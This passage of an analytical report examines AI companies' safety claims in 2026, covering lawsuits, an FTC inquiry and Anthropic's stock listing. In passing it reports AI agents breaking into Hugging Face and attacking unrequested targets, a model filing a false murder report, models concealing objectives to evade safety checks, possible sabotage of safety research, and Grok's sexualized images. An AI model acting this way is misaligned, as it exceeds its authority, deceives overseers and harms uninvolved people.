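The outside evaluators are the best evidence for Anthropic's theory, because Altman said OpenAI was following its rival. OpenAI also influenced Anthropic, whose new method of monitoring business customers without storing their data closely resembled one that OpenAI had previewed shortly before. Nolan saw the two companies competing to look more attuned to safety without slowing down so much that customers left.

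But Anthropic had published its first safety policy almost three years before the break-in, and in that time competition over safety had not led OpenAI to monitor all its training runs. The accidents explain the timing much better. A rival's example seems to matter once a company is under pressure to act, because the company can adopt a measure that another developer has already tried and survived. On this reading, the accidents and the authorities determined when OpenAI acted in 2026, and Anthropic's example influenced which measures it took.

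OpenAI also changed its tone on regulation. After reportedly using legal threats against supporters of California's SB 53, it now calls for mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities and supports four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments. It also plans to found a standards body with Google and Anthropic by early 2027, which is closer to Kaplan's idea of companies moving together than to a race.

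### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, who had helped lead OpenAI's now-disbanded superalignment team, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month. SSI promised to make only one product, a safe superintelligence (an AI more capable than people in nearly every field), and to sell nothing until that was ready. The founders argued that this would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure, the kind Jan Leike had complained about when he left OpenAI.

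Investors paid a great deal for this promise. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that SSI raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $30 billion, six times its value the previous September. It then had about 20 employees, which works out to roughly $1.5 billion per employee. Its website had little beyond a 223-word mission statement, and job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking box. A later valuation was $32 billion.

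In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake in SSI and agreed to supply its newest computers, which SSI expects to multiply its computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia invested only after getting "rare access" to SSI's research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). This is the closest thing to an outside inspection that SSI has disclosed, but it provides little evidence about safety. Nvidia, which sells the computers, wanted to know whether the research was promising enough to justify more of them. SSI had given no public demonstration in two years.

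SSI's promise is an extreme case of the credence goods problem, because the public has no product to judge. The promise cost the company revenue if it had anything to sell, but its founders could depend on investors instead of customers, and investors eventually want a return. OpenAI's founders also hoped to escape financial pressure by relying on donors, until training became too expensive.

The same pressure may now be reaching SSI. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company had raised $7 billion and might be about to unveil a product. Gilad (2026), in the newspaper's Hebrew edition, described a product that would overcome the limited memory of current models and adapt to each user in real time. That sounds much more like a better chatbot than a finished superintelligence. Sutskever had already said in a November 2025 interview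 that there might be value in letting the public see powerful AI before it was complete. This is essentially OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. It may be right, but following it would leave very little of SSI's distinctive promise.

### Microsoft's "humanist superintelligence"

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, meaning very capable systems that always serve people and stay within limits that people set. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and emphasized systems for particular problems, such as diagnosing disease or finding cleaner sources of energy, rather than the highly autonomous AI described in OpenAI's Charter. He had also argued that companies should build AI for people, not AI that seems to be a person. This sets Microsoft apart from Anthropic, whose researchers study whether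 models might have interests of their own.

The technical argument has some merit. A system that designs battery materials doesn't need to browse the internet or write its own software, so its makers can withhold those abilities and have less to contain. But general models have mostly done better in the market, and Microsoft sells them. It is also a major shareholder in OpenAI and has agreed to invest in Anthropic. If OpenAI builds the autonomous system that Suleyman warns against, Microsoft's shareholders will profit from it.

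Suleyman told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape human control. He didn't say what test result would count as a threat or who would decide. Anthropic's 2023 promise at least listed thresholds, but the company still found them too hard to apply. The timing also suggests a commercial motive. Nine days before the announcement, a new agreement with OpenAI had freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own, and it needed to give customers a reason to want another developer.

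### xAI and the claim to truth

Elon Musk argues that the usual idea of safe AI is itself dangerous. He says that rivals train their models to be "woke," which he equates with teaching them to lie, and in 2023 he founded xAI to build a "maximum truth-seeking" AI. In February 2024 he could point to an embarrassing failure at Google, which suspended Gemini's images of people after it produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. Musk also claims that truth-seeking would prevent a catastrophe, because an AI that wants to understand the universe would find humans interesting and keep them around. This argument is weak because an AI could find humans interesting and still harm them, as biologists do with mice.

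It is easier to check whether an AI is truthful in daily use than whether it will help prevent disaster, and xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a poor record on truthfulness. In May 2025 it inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July, after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler," and the company apologized. Users then found that a newer version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, which is not seeking the truth in any ordinary sense.

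At the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X had Grok alter photographs to show real women, and some children, in sexualized poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature. The principle of truth-seeking had given Grok no reason to refuse these requests, because a request for a fake picture is not a question of fact. The other frontier developers' rules about misuse would have covered them.

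None of this seems to have kept businesses away from Musk's AI company for long. In October 2026 it gained customers faster than any other AI company among Ramp's clients. Musk has also attacked Anthropic on moral grounds. In February 2026 he accused Claude of hating white people, Asians and men, and called it "misanthropic and evil." His company later agreed to sell Anthropic computing power. Musk may have changed his mind about Anthropic, but if he still believed the charge, he was agreeing to help a model he considered evil to grow. The deal is also awkward for Anthropic, which says it must stay at the frontier so that less careful developers don't set the pace, but is now paying one of those developers for the computing power to stay there.

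## Lawsuits and investigations over safety claims

Customers have seldom punished AI companies for falling short of their safety claims, and investors have sometimes rewarded companies that did. In 2026, state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and misleading business practices, opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Unlike customers, these officials can demand a company's internal records and compare them with its advertising.

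### What counts as deception

The FTC set out its rule on deception in a 1983 policy statement, and most states apply something similar. A company breaks the rule if three things are true:

1. It makes a representation. This can be a statement or a picture, or an omission, such as leaving out a known danger.
2. The representation is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. The government doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.
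3. The representation is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers decide to buy or use.

The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a developer should test its filter before calling it effective.

Companies may still praise themselves in terms too vague to prove or disprove. Courts treat such praise as puffery, on the theory that reasonable buyers don't rely on it. These invented sentences show roughly which claims count as puffery.

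| Sentence | Likely treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We build AI you can trust." | Puffery | No particular fact would make it false |
| "We care deeply about safety." | Puffery | It describes an attitude |
| "Outside experts test every model before release." | Checkable | Either they did or they didn't |
| "Parents get an alert if a child mentions self-harm." | Checkable | Anyone can try it |
| "Ours is the safest chatbot for children." | Disputed | It sounds like a boast, but parents may assume the company compared products |

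A vague safety claim can be legally risky in some circumstances. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. The Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that Boeing already knew the flight control software had a safety problem, and in 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing.

A promise about the future is harder to challenge in court, because a company that breaks one has not necessarily lied. The promise is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it. Someone suing Anthropic over its abandoned promise to pause would need evidence of what its founders intended in 2023, and would have to account for the policy's own statement that the company could change it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, and a cautious lawyer would prefer the "public goals"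 in Anthropic's 2026 policy to "we commit to pause."

### Florida's case against OpenAI

The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, and named Sam Altman personally as a defendant. Two of the ten counts are mainly about what OpenAI told the public. Most of the others, such as negligence and defective design, concern how it built, tested and ran ChatGPT.

The state objects to several statements, including a LinkedIn message to parents that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and a passage on OpenAI's website that describes safety as "core to our mission." It also cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket," and advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm without mentioning that it makes mistakes.

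The message to parents is the claim most open to challenge, because "by default" describes what happens when a parent does nothing. According to the complaint, the free version of ChatGPT does not check users' ages. Parents receive alerts only if they link their account to the child's, and then only in "limited situations." OpenAI could answer that "helps" means some protection, not complete protection, and that some of its safeguards are automatic.

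OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission" is close to puffery, so Florida tries to show that the company's conduct contradicted it. The state alleges that in 2024 OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and cut months of testing to one week. It also alleges that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida draws most of these allegations from press reports and former employees. If the case continues, the state can demand the underlying records.

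OpenAI promised its superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Florida alleges that the team received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's total, but overlooks that the promise didn't cover computing power secured after that date. The total is unlikely to have grown enough in the team's ten months for 2 percent of it to equal the promised amount, but OpenAI could still argue that it had more than three years left to provide the rest.

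Florida cites several deaths to show that ChatGPT is unsafe for teenagers. One is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot. A 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate may be more useful for the deception claim, because others can repeat it. Researchers posing as teenagers found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed, personalized plans for drug use or extreme dieting. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, so the test covered an earlier version of the product. A court would have to compare each advertisement with ChatGPT as it was when the advertisement ran.

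In response to the lawsuits, OpenAI said it had "put in place industry-leading protections and policies," according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*. "Industry-leading" may be puffery.

Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which includes deception that the company should have known about. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If ten advertisements each reached 100,000 people in Florida, the maximum would be $100,000 counting each advertisement as a violation, or $10 billion counting each person's viewing.

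### Ten more states

On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* reports that all are Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, a Democrat. Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, accused OpenAI of misleading people into believing that ChatGPT was "a safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first." He argued that this made people trust and rely on it more, which brought OpenAI more users, personal data and revenue. This is the states' case for materiality, and it is easy to accept for claims about children's safety, since few parents would knowingly give a child a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

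Arizona's lawsuit against OpenAI also challenges ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's App Store. The state treats the rating as a representation that drug references, sexual content and violence are infrequent, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*.

The number of suits makes the evidence look broader than it is. Iowa accuses OpenAI of offering minors a tool that "feigns human compassion to collect their data with no parental oversight," the same words Florida used in June. Texas sued later in October and used several nearly identical sentences, which appear in The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The states seem to have shared much of their case, so their agreement adds little proof. The suits still put pressure on OpenAI, which has to defend itself before many judges under different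 laws.

OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that the company introduced a version for teenagers in August, with stronger safeguards around suicide and sexual conversations, and that many of the allegations may concern earlier events. The states reply that the new safeguards don't prove the chatbot is safe enough now. The safeguards also don't excuse earlier advertising, though they may reduce the need for a court order.

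Some of the states also cite OpenAI's escaped agents. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas wants to restrict the testing of advanced AI and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards. This goes far beyond correcting an advertisement. It is harder to argue that OpenAI's assurances about its laboratory affected people's decisions to use ChatGPT, because someone who uses it for homework isn't directly harmed when a test model breaks into Hugging Face.

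California sued on November 16 over the same assurances, but its case depends less on the buyer's decision. Attorney General Rob Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a danger to the community at large, and violates the state's unfair competition law. He also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to his office, OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. In August, OpenAI had disclosed that it did not monitor every training run in which a model used software tools. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, it came close to conceding the deception claim with that disclosure.

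OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His objection to the state's choice of defendant is reasonable, and Bonta had said in September that he was also looking closely at Anthropic. But the objection does not address the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own controls. OpenAI also says it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the break-in, while Bonta's office says the company answered its subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

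### The federal inquiry

In the same week as the eight states' suits, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the request also covers marketing materials. Investigators can compare the marketing materials with the other documents to see whether staff knew of a problem when the company was advertising its safeguards, so an inquiry into accidents could become a deception case.

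A subpoena is a demand for information and does not accuse the company of breaking the law. Later in October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies that it did not name. It has said little publicly about the inquiry. Anthropic had warned prospective investors that it might face disproportionate oversight, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*.

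Anthropic has reason to be suspicious of the FTC's demand for its executives' testimony. A federal judge had ruled in August that the government punished the company for its public statements about the Pentagon. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reports that the FTC confirmed the demand on the day Anthropic published its S-1, but would not say whether it had sent similar demands to OpenAI's leaders. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on a White House task force on AI.

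Anthropic and OpenAI were obvious subjects for an inquiry because both had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. One of Anthropic's models had also sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. A source told Axios that the FTC planned to question top executives at both companies, Engadget reported. When the agency opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, it wrote to OpenAI, Google's parent company and four others but not to Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC launches inquiry into AI chatbot companions and their effects on children*. The choice of companies therefore looks reasonable. Whether OpenAI's executives also have to testify will be better evidence of the FTC's neutrality than either side's statements.

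Anthropic told investors that its reputation for safety could win or lose it customers. That comes close to saying that its safety claims are material, which may make one part of a deception case easier to prove. The FTC would still have to find a specific claim that was misleading.

### What shareholders can sue over

Private investors can sue a company that deceives them, but a stock market listing adds many more possible plaintiffs and a public price that shows what they lost. Federal law gives shareholders two main ways to sue. People who bought shares issued in a public offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration document, and they don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. People who bought because of later statements, such as those in an interview or a blog post, must show that the company knew the statement was false or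 was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out.

Suppose a company says that outside experts test every model, and its shares trade at $100. A leak then shows that the experts tested only half of them, and the price falls to $85 on a day when the whole market falls 5 percent. A shareholder's legal claim would be worth about $10 a share, because roughly $5 of the $15 loss would have happened anyway.

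Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and it ended the first day at $1.75 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropics IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. Investors who bought at the offering price would have a loss to sue over only if the shares fell more than about 14 percent from that close.

Anthropic also has some protection against investor lawsuits because it disclosed more than 90 pages of risks, including "existential risks to humanity" (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). Investors can hardly claim surprise at a danger the company described at length. The protection is weaker if a company presents a risk as a possibility when it has already happened.

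Just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while backing away from its commitments, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. The accusation resembles the start of a shareholder complaint, but such a complaint would be weak. Anthropic had announced nine months earlier that it was dropping its promise to pause, so people who bought shares in November could have known. Those who invested while the promise was in force have a better argument that they were deceived, but their shares have risen enormously in value.

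Future statements carry more risk. On the first day of trading, Dario Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles per hour but was choosing something like 90 and taking time to work out how to do so safely. A court might dismiss the comparison as a figure of speech. But if internal records showed that the company had not slowed down at all, shareholders who later lost money could argue that he had misled them about a fact.

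No shareholder appears to have sued a frontier developer over a safety promise by early December 2026.

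## Anthropic's stock market listing

In autumn 2026 Anthropic made its safety claim to a new audience, investors who might buy its shares on the stock market. In the same weeks two of its researchers left and issued public warnings, and a coalition that included leading AI safety advocates told the public not to believe the claim.

### A resignation in September

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, in a thread that Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes at length. He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the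 decade. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and suggested preventing a race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon had joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that employees' stock vests after six months, and he left after four. Giving up that stock shortly before a listing cost him money, which makes his stated fear more believable. He still held stock in OpenAI, which might gain from a rival's embarrassment, but he criticized OpenAI just as harshly. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead. His resignation is therefore good evidence that he was afraid, but it does little to show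 that the company had done anything wrong.

A colleague's reply probably did more to confirm Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In the rest of his reply, which Davis reproduces in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence."

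Hubinger, who kept his job, agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about whether someone who sees it should work at Anthropic. In November the wider safety community split over much the same question. On September 11 Joe Benton, who had led an Anthropic team studying how people can supervise AI systems, said he had left two weeks earlier to inform the public from outside the company (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026)).

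### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

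He proposed three steps, and Anthropic promised to take only one of them by itself.

| Step | Who would have to act | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators: outside testers with access like an employee's, who check safety practices, report incidents and examine training | Each frontier developer | To do it alone, immediately |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government help where the law restricts such agreements | To take part if the others do |
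| Coordination with authoritarian governments | The United States and its allies | Nothing, since a company can't do this |

Anthropic had promised to let outsiders watch, but readers who saw only the headlines could easily have thought it was slowing down. Six weeks later, Mowshowitz found the same division between outside scrutiny and slowing down in the S-1, and summarized it as a refusal to pace the frontier alone. The position follows from Jared Kaplan's argument in February that stopping alone helps nobody.

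Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that it was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act by themselves. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This reasonably explains why delay has become more valuable, but Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause about seven months before he said that safety researchers needed more time.

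Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that Amodei was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (initial public offering). He also rejected Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, arguing that bankers listen to supervisors because the government can punish the bank, while a testing group such as METR has no such power.

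Delaying the share sale would not have made any model safer. Karpf's criticism is stronger if the sale commits Anthropic to growth, and the company had already made commitments that are hard to reconcile with stopping. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's cloud computing agreements total around $450 billion over seven to ten years, or roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a week, and it cannot cancel most of that spending. Anthropic could use the computing to serve customers during a pause in training, and it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could survive a pause of several months. A long pause would be far more expensive than in 2023, when the company promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford one.

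Other companies' leaders welcomed the essay. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk endorsed the idea but thought research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic had made most of its plan conditional on help from governments, but they did not want to give it. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins," and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

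On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which was more than it had promised. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces his post. Anthropic slowed down alone, and the delay gave some substance to Amodei's remark about driving at 90 miles per hour instead of 200. But outsiders don't know the original schedule, so they can't tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway. The embedded evaluators may be able to find out.

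### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 became public on October 26. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside Anthropic share this concern.

Some of the more specific warnings are more informative, because they describe problems that Anthropic already has:

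- Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the models that come after it.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result."
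- The insurance industry as a whole may not have enough money to cover a catastrophic accident.

Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic described the same use of Claude as a strength, a "virtuous cycle" in which each version helps to build the next. Mint reports that Claude accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. Anthropic therefore told investors in one document that using AI to build AI is the source of its lead and may leave it unable to tell what its models are doing, and both could be true.

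Two critics faulted the disclosures for opposite reasons. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, thought Anthropic wrote at length about what could go wrong for shareholders and very little about the dangers to everyone else. He wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. But the filing focuses on shareholders because the government requires it to explain why the shares might lose value. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on its models, which are closer to what he wants.

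Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. The company's other statements support him. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, and Hubinger said publicly in September that there was no plan. The phrase "existential risks" accurately summarizes those views, but a reader could take it for a routine legal precaution.

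### Who controls the company now

Anthropic told investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The most concrete difference is in its shares, which are divided into five classes, according to Mowshowitz and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
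|---|---|---|
| A | The public | The remaining 49.9 percent of ordinary votes |
| N | Google, Amazon and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | No vote, but the shares become Class A when sold |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders, which holds a single share | 50.1 percent of ordinary votes |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity | Votes on special matters only |
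| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of a majority of the board |

The Class F share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1 percent of the votes however many new shares the company issues, so on ordinary questions they win even if every other shareholder votes against them. They could sell almost all their stock and still keep that share. Many other technology founders hold shares with ten votes each, as Google's did in 2004, and lose influence as they sell them. Jarvis notes Anthropic's warning that its share structure may make it hard for shareholders to replace directors and managers.

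The trust still elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to defeat their board in 2023.

Class E votes go mainly to the employees who have pledged the most to charity. Many of them may be among those who care most about the company's purpose, and they might side with the trust in a dispute over safety. But a pause that cut the share price would also cut the value of their gifts. Mowshowitz also doubts that the trustees would start such a dispute, because he thinks the trust focuses on good corporate governance and little on AI safety. The founders' share will eventually lapse when enough of them have left, and the trust will then be in charge.

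The listing gave outside investors one new power by lowering the stake they need to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose. A shareholder previously needed 2 percent of the stock, which would be $30 billion at the offering price. Now $2 million is enough, or about 24,000 shares at the $83 price that The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported before the listing. Shareholders who think Anthropic neglects safety can now sue much more easily, as can those who think it neglects profit. Both groups would have difficulty winning, since the directors keep their wide legal discretion.

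The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. The pledges are voluntary, but they weaken the suspicion that the founders are motivated by money. If a founder owned 2 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a long pause cut the share price by a third, the founder's $30 billion stake would lose $10 billion. With the pledge, the founder would personally lose $2 billion and the charities would lose the other $8 billion. A founder who believes that those charities save lives may care as much about their loss as about a personal one, and so have nearly as strong a reason to keep the price high as without the pledge.

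Anthropic is also giving 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the offering price, to the Public Benefit Fund. The OpenAI Foundation's share of OpenAI is about five times as large, but unlike Anthropic, OpenAI began as a charity.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, three sentences in which the signatories urge people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power. At least 80 prominent people initially signed, according to The National, and the number later passed 1,000. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholars Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and the leaders of more than ten AI safety and advocacy groups.

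The coalition is unusually broad. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, wants AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon, better known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement to speed it up. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything." Their disagreement makes it harder to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint. It also explains why the signatories propose nothing specific, since Elmore and Verdon could not agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Many signatories are mathematicians, philosophers or novelists with no special knowledge of the company, and a few have a business interest. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, distributes open models that compete with Claude, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI.

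Each accusation can be compared with what Anthropic has written and done.

One criticism of Anthropic is that it warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first." The warning appears in Amodei's essay and in the S-1. The "virtuous cycle" and Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan support the charge of racing. Amodei denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." But he admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the strategy works better when Anthropic is in the lead and that being ahead speeds up the field. He wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which people would no longer be involved. Anthropic can fairly say that it has not reached that point.

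Max Tegmark, a physicist and one of the signatories, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn in public while boasting to prospective investors "in private." However, the boast that anyone can check was in a public filing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* adds that Anthropic has pursued self-improvement more aggressively than any other company because it has concentrated on coding. That comparison is harder to establish, since OpenAI sells a rival coding agent and has described the same dynamic in its own research.

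One accusation is that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public." Anthropic hardly disputes this. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that hours before trading began, its president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at the Nasdaq exchange that a "safety-first" culture set the company apart. Her brother, Dario Amodei, says the reputation helps with hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies, he says, almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this a cool dynamic but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in. Using a reputation to recruit people is wrong only if the reputation is false, so this accusation depends on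 the others.

Anthropic has been accused of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges." It did weaken them in February, but it announced the change openly. The word "quietly" better fits a document that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin raised in October. He wrote that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, with nothing binding on the models it uses internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

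Critics say Anthropic has "lobbied for self-serving regulation." The most recent evidence is a draft federal bill that leaked in October after Anthropic had shared it with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden much state law on AI safety. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

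Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a post in reply from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment. He added that Anthropic had always wanted federal law to override state law only narrowly, and that it would change the wording to keep more power for the states. Mowshowitz found this better than a refusal but still unacceptable, because a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for.

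In June, Amodei argued publicly that the government should have the power to block model releases. In September, his staff circulated a bill that critics thought would make blocking difficult. By November 30, according to Hot Air's summary, he was proposing that the government be able to block both the training and release of a model through an administrative process. Either the company took the criticism seriously or the bill had never matched his views. Either way, the accusation fits the September draft better than the November proposal.

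Nobody can check the claim that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" without defining a safe company. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the letter criticizes the company's position and is not a technical test of its models. If "safe" means that the company knows how to control what it is building, Hubinger had already conceded that it does not. If it means safer than OpenAI or xAI, the signatories offer no comparison. In their introduction they write that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company," which overlooks Safe Superintelligence.

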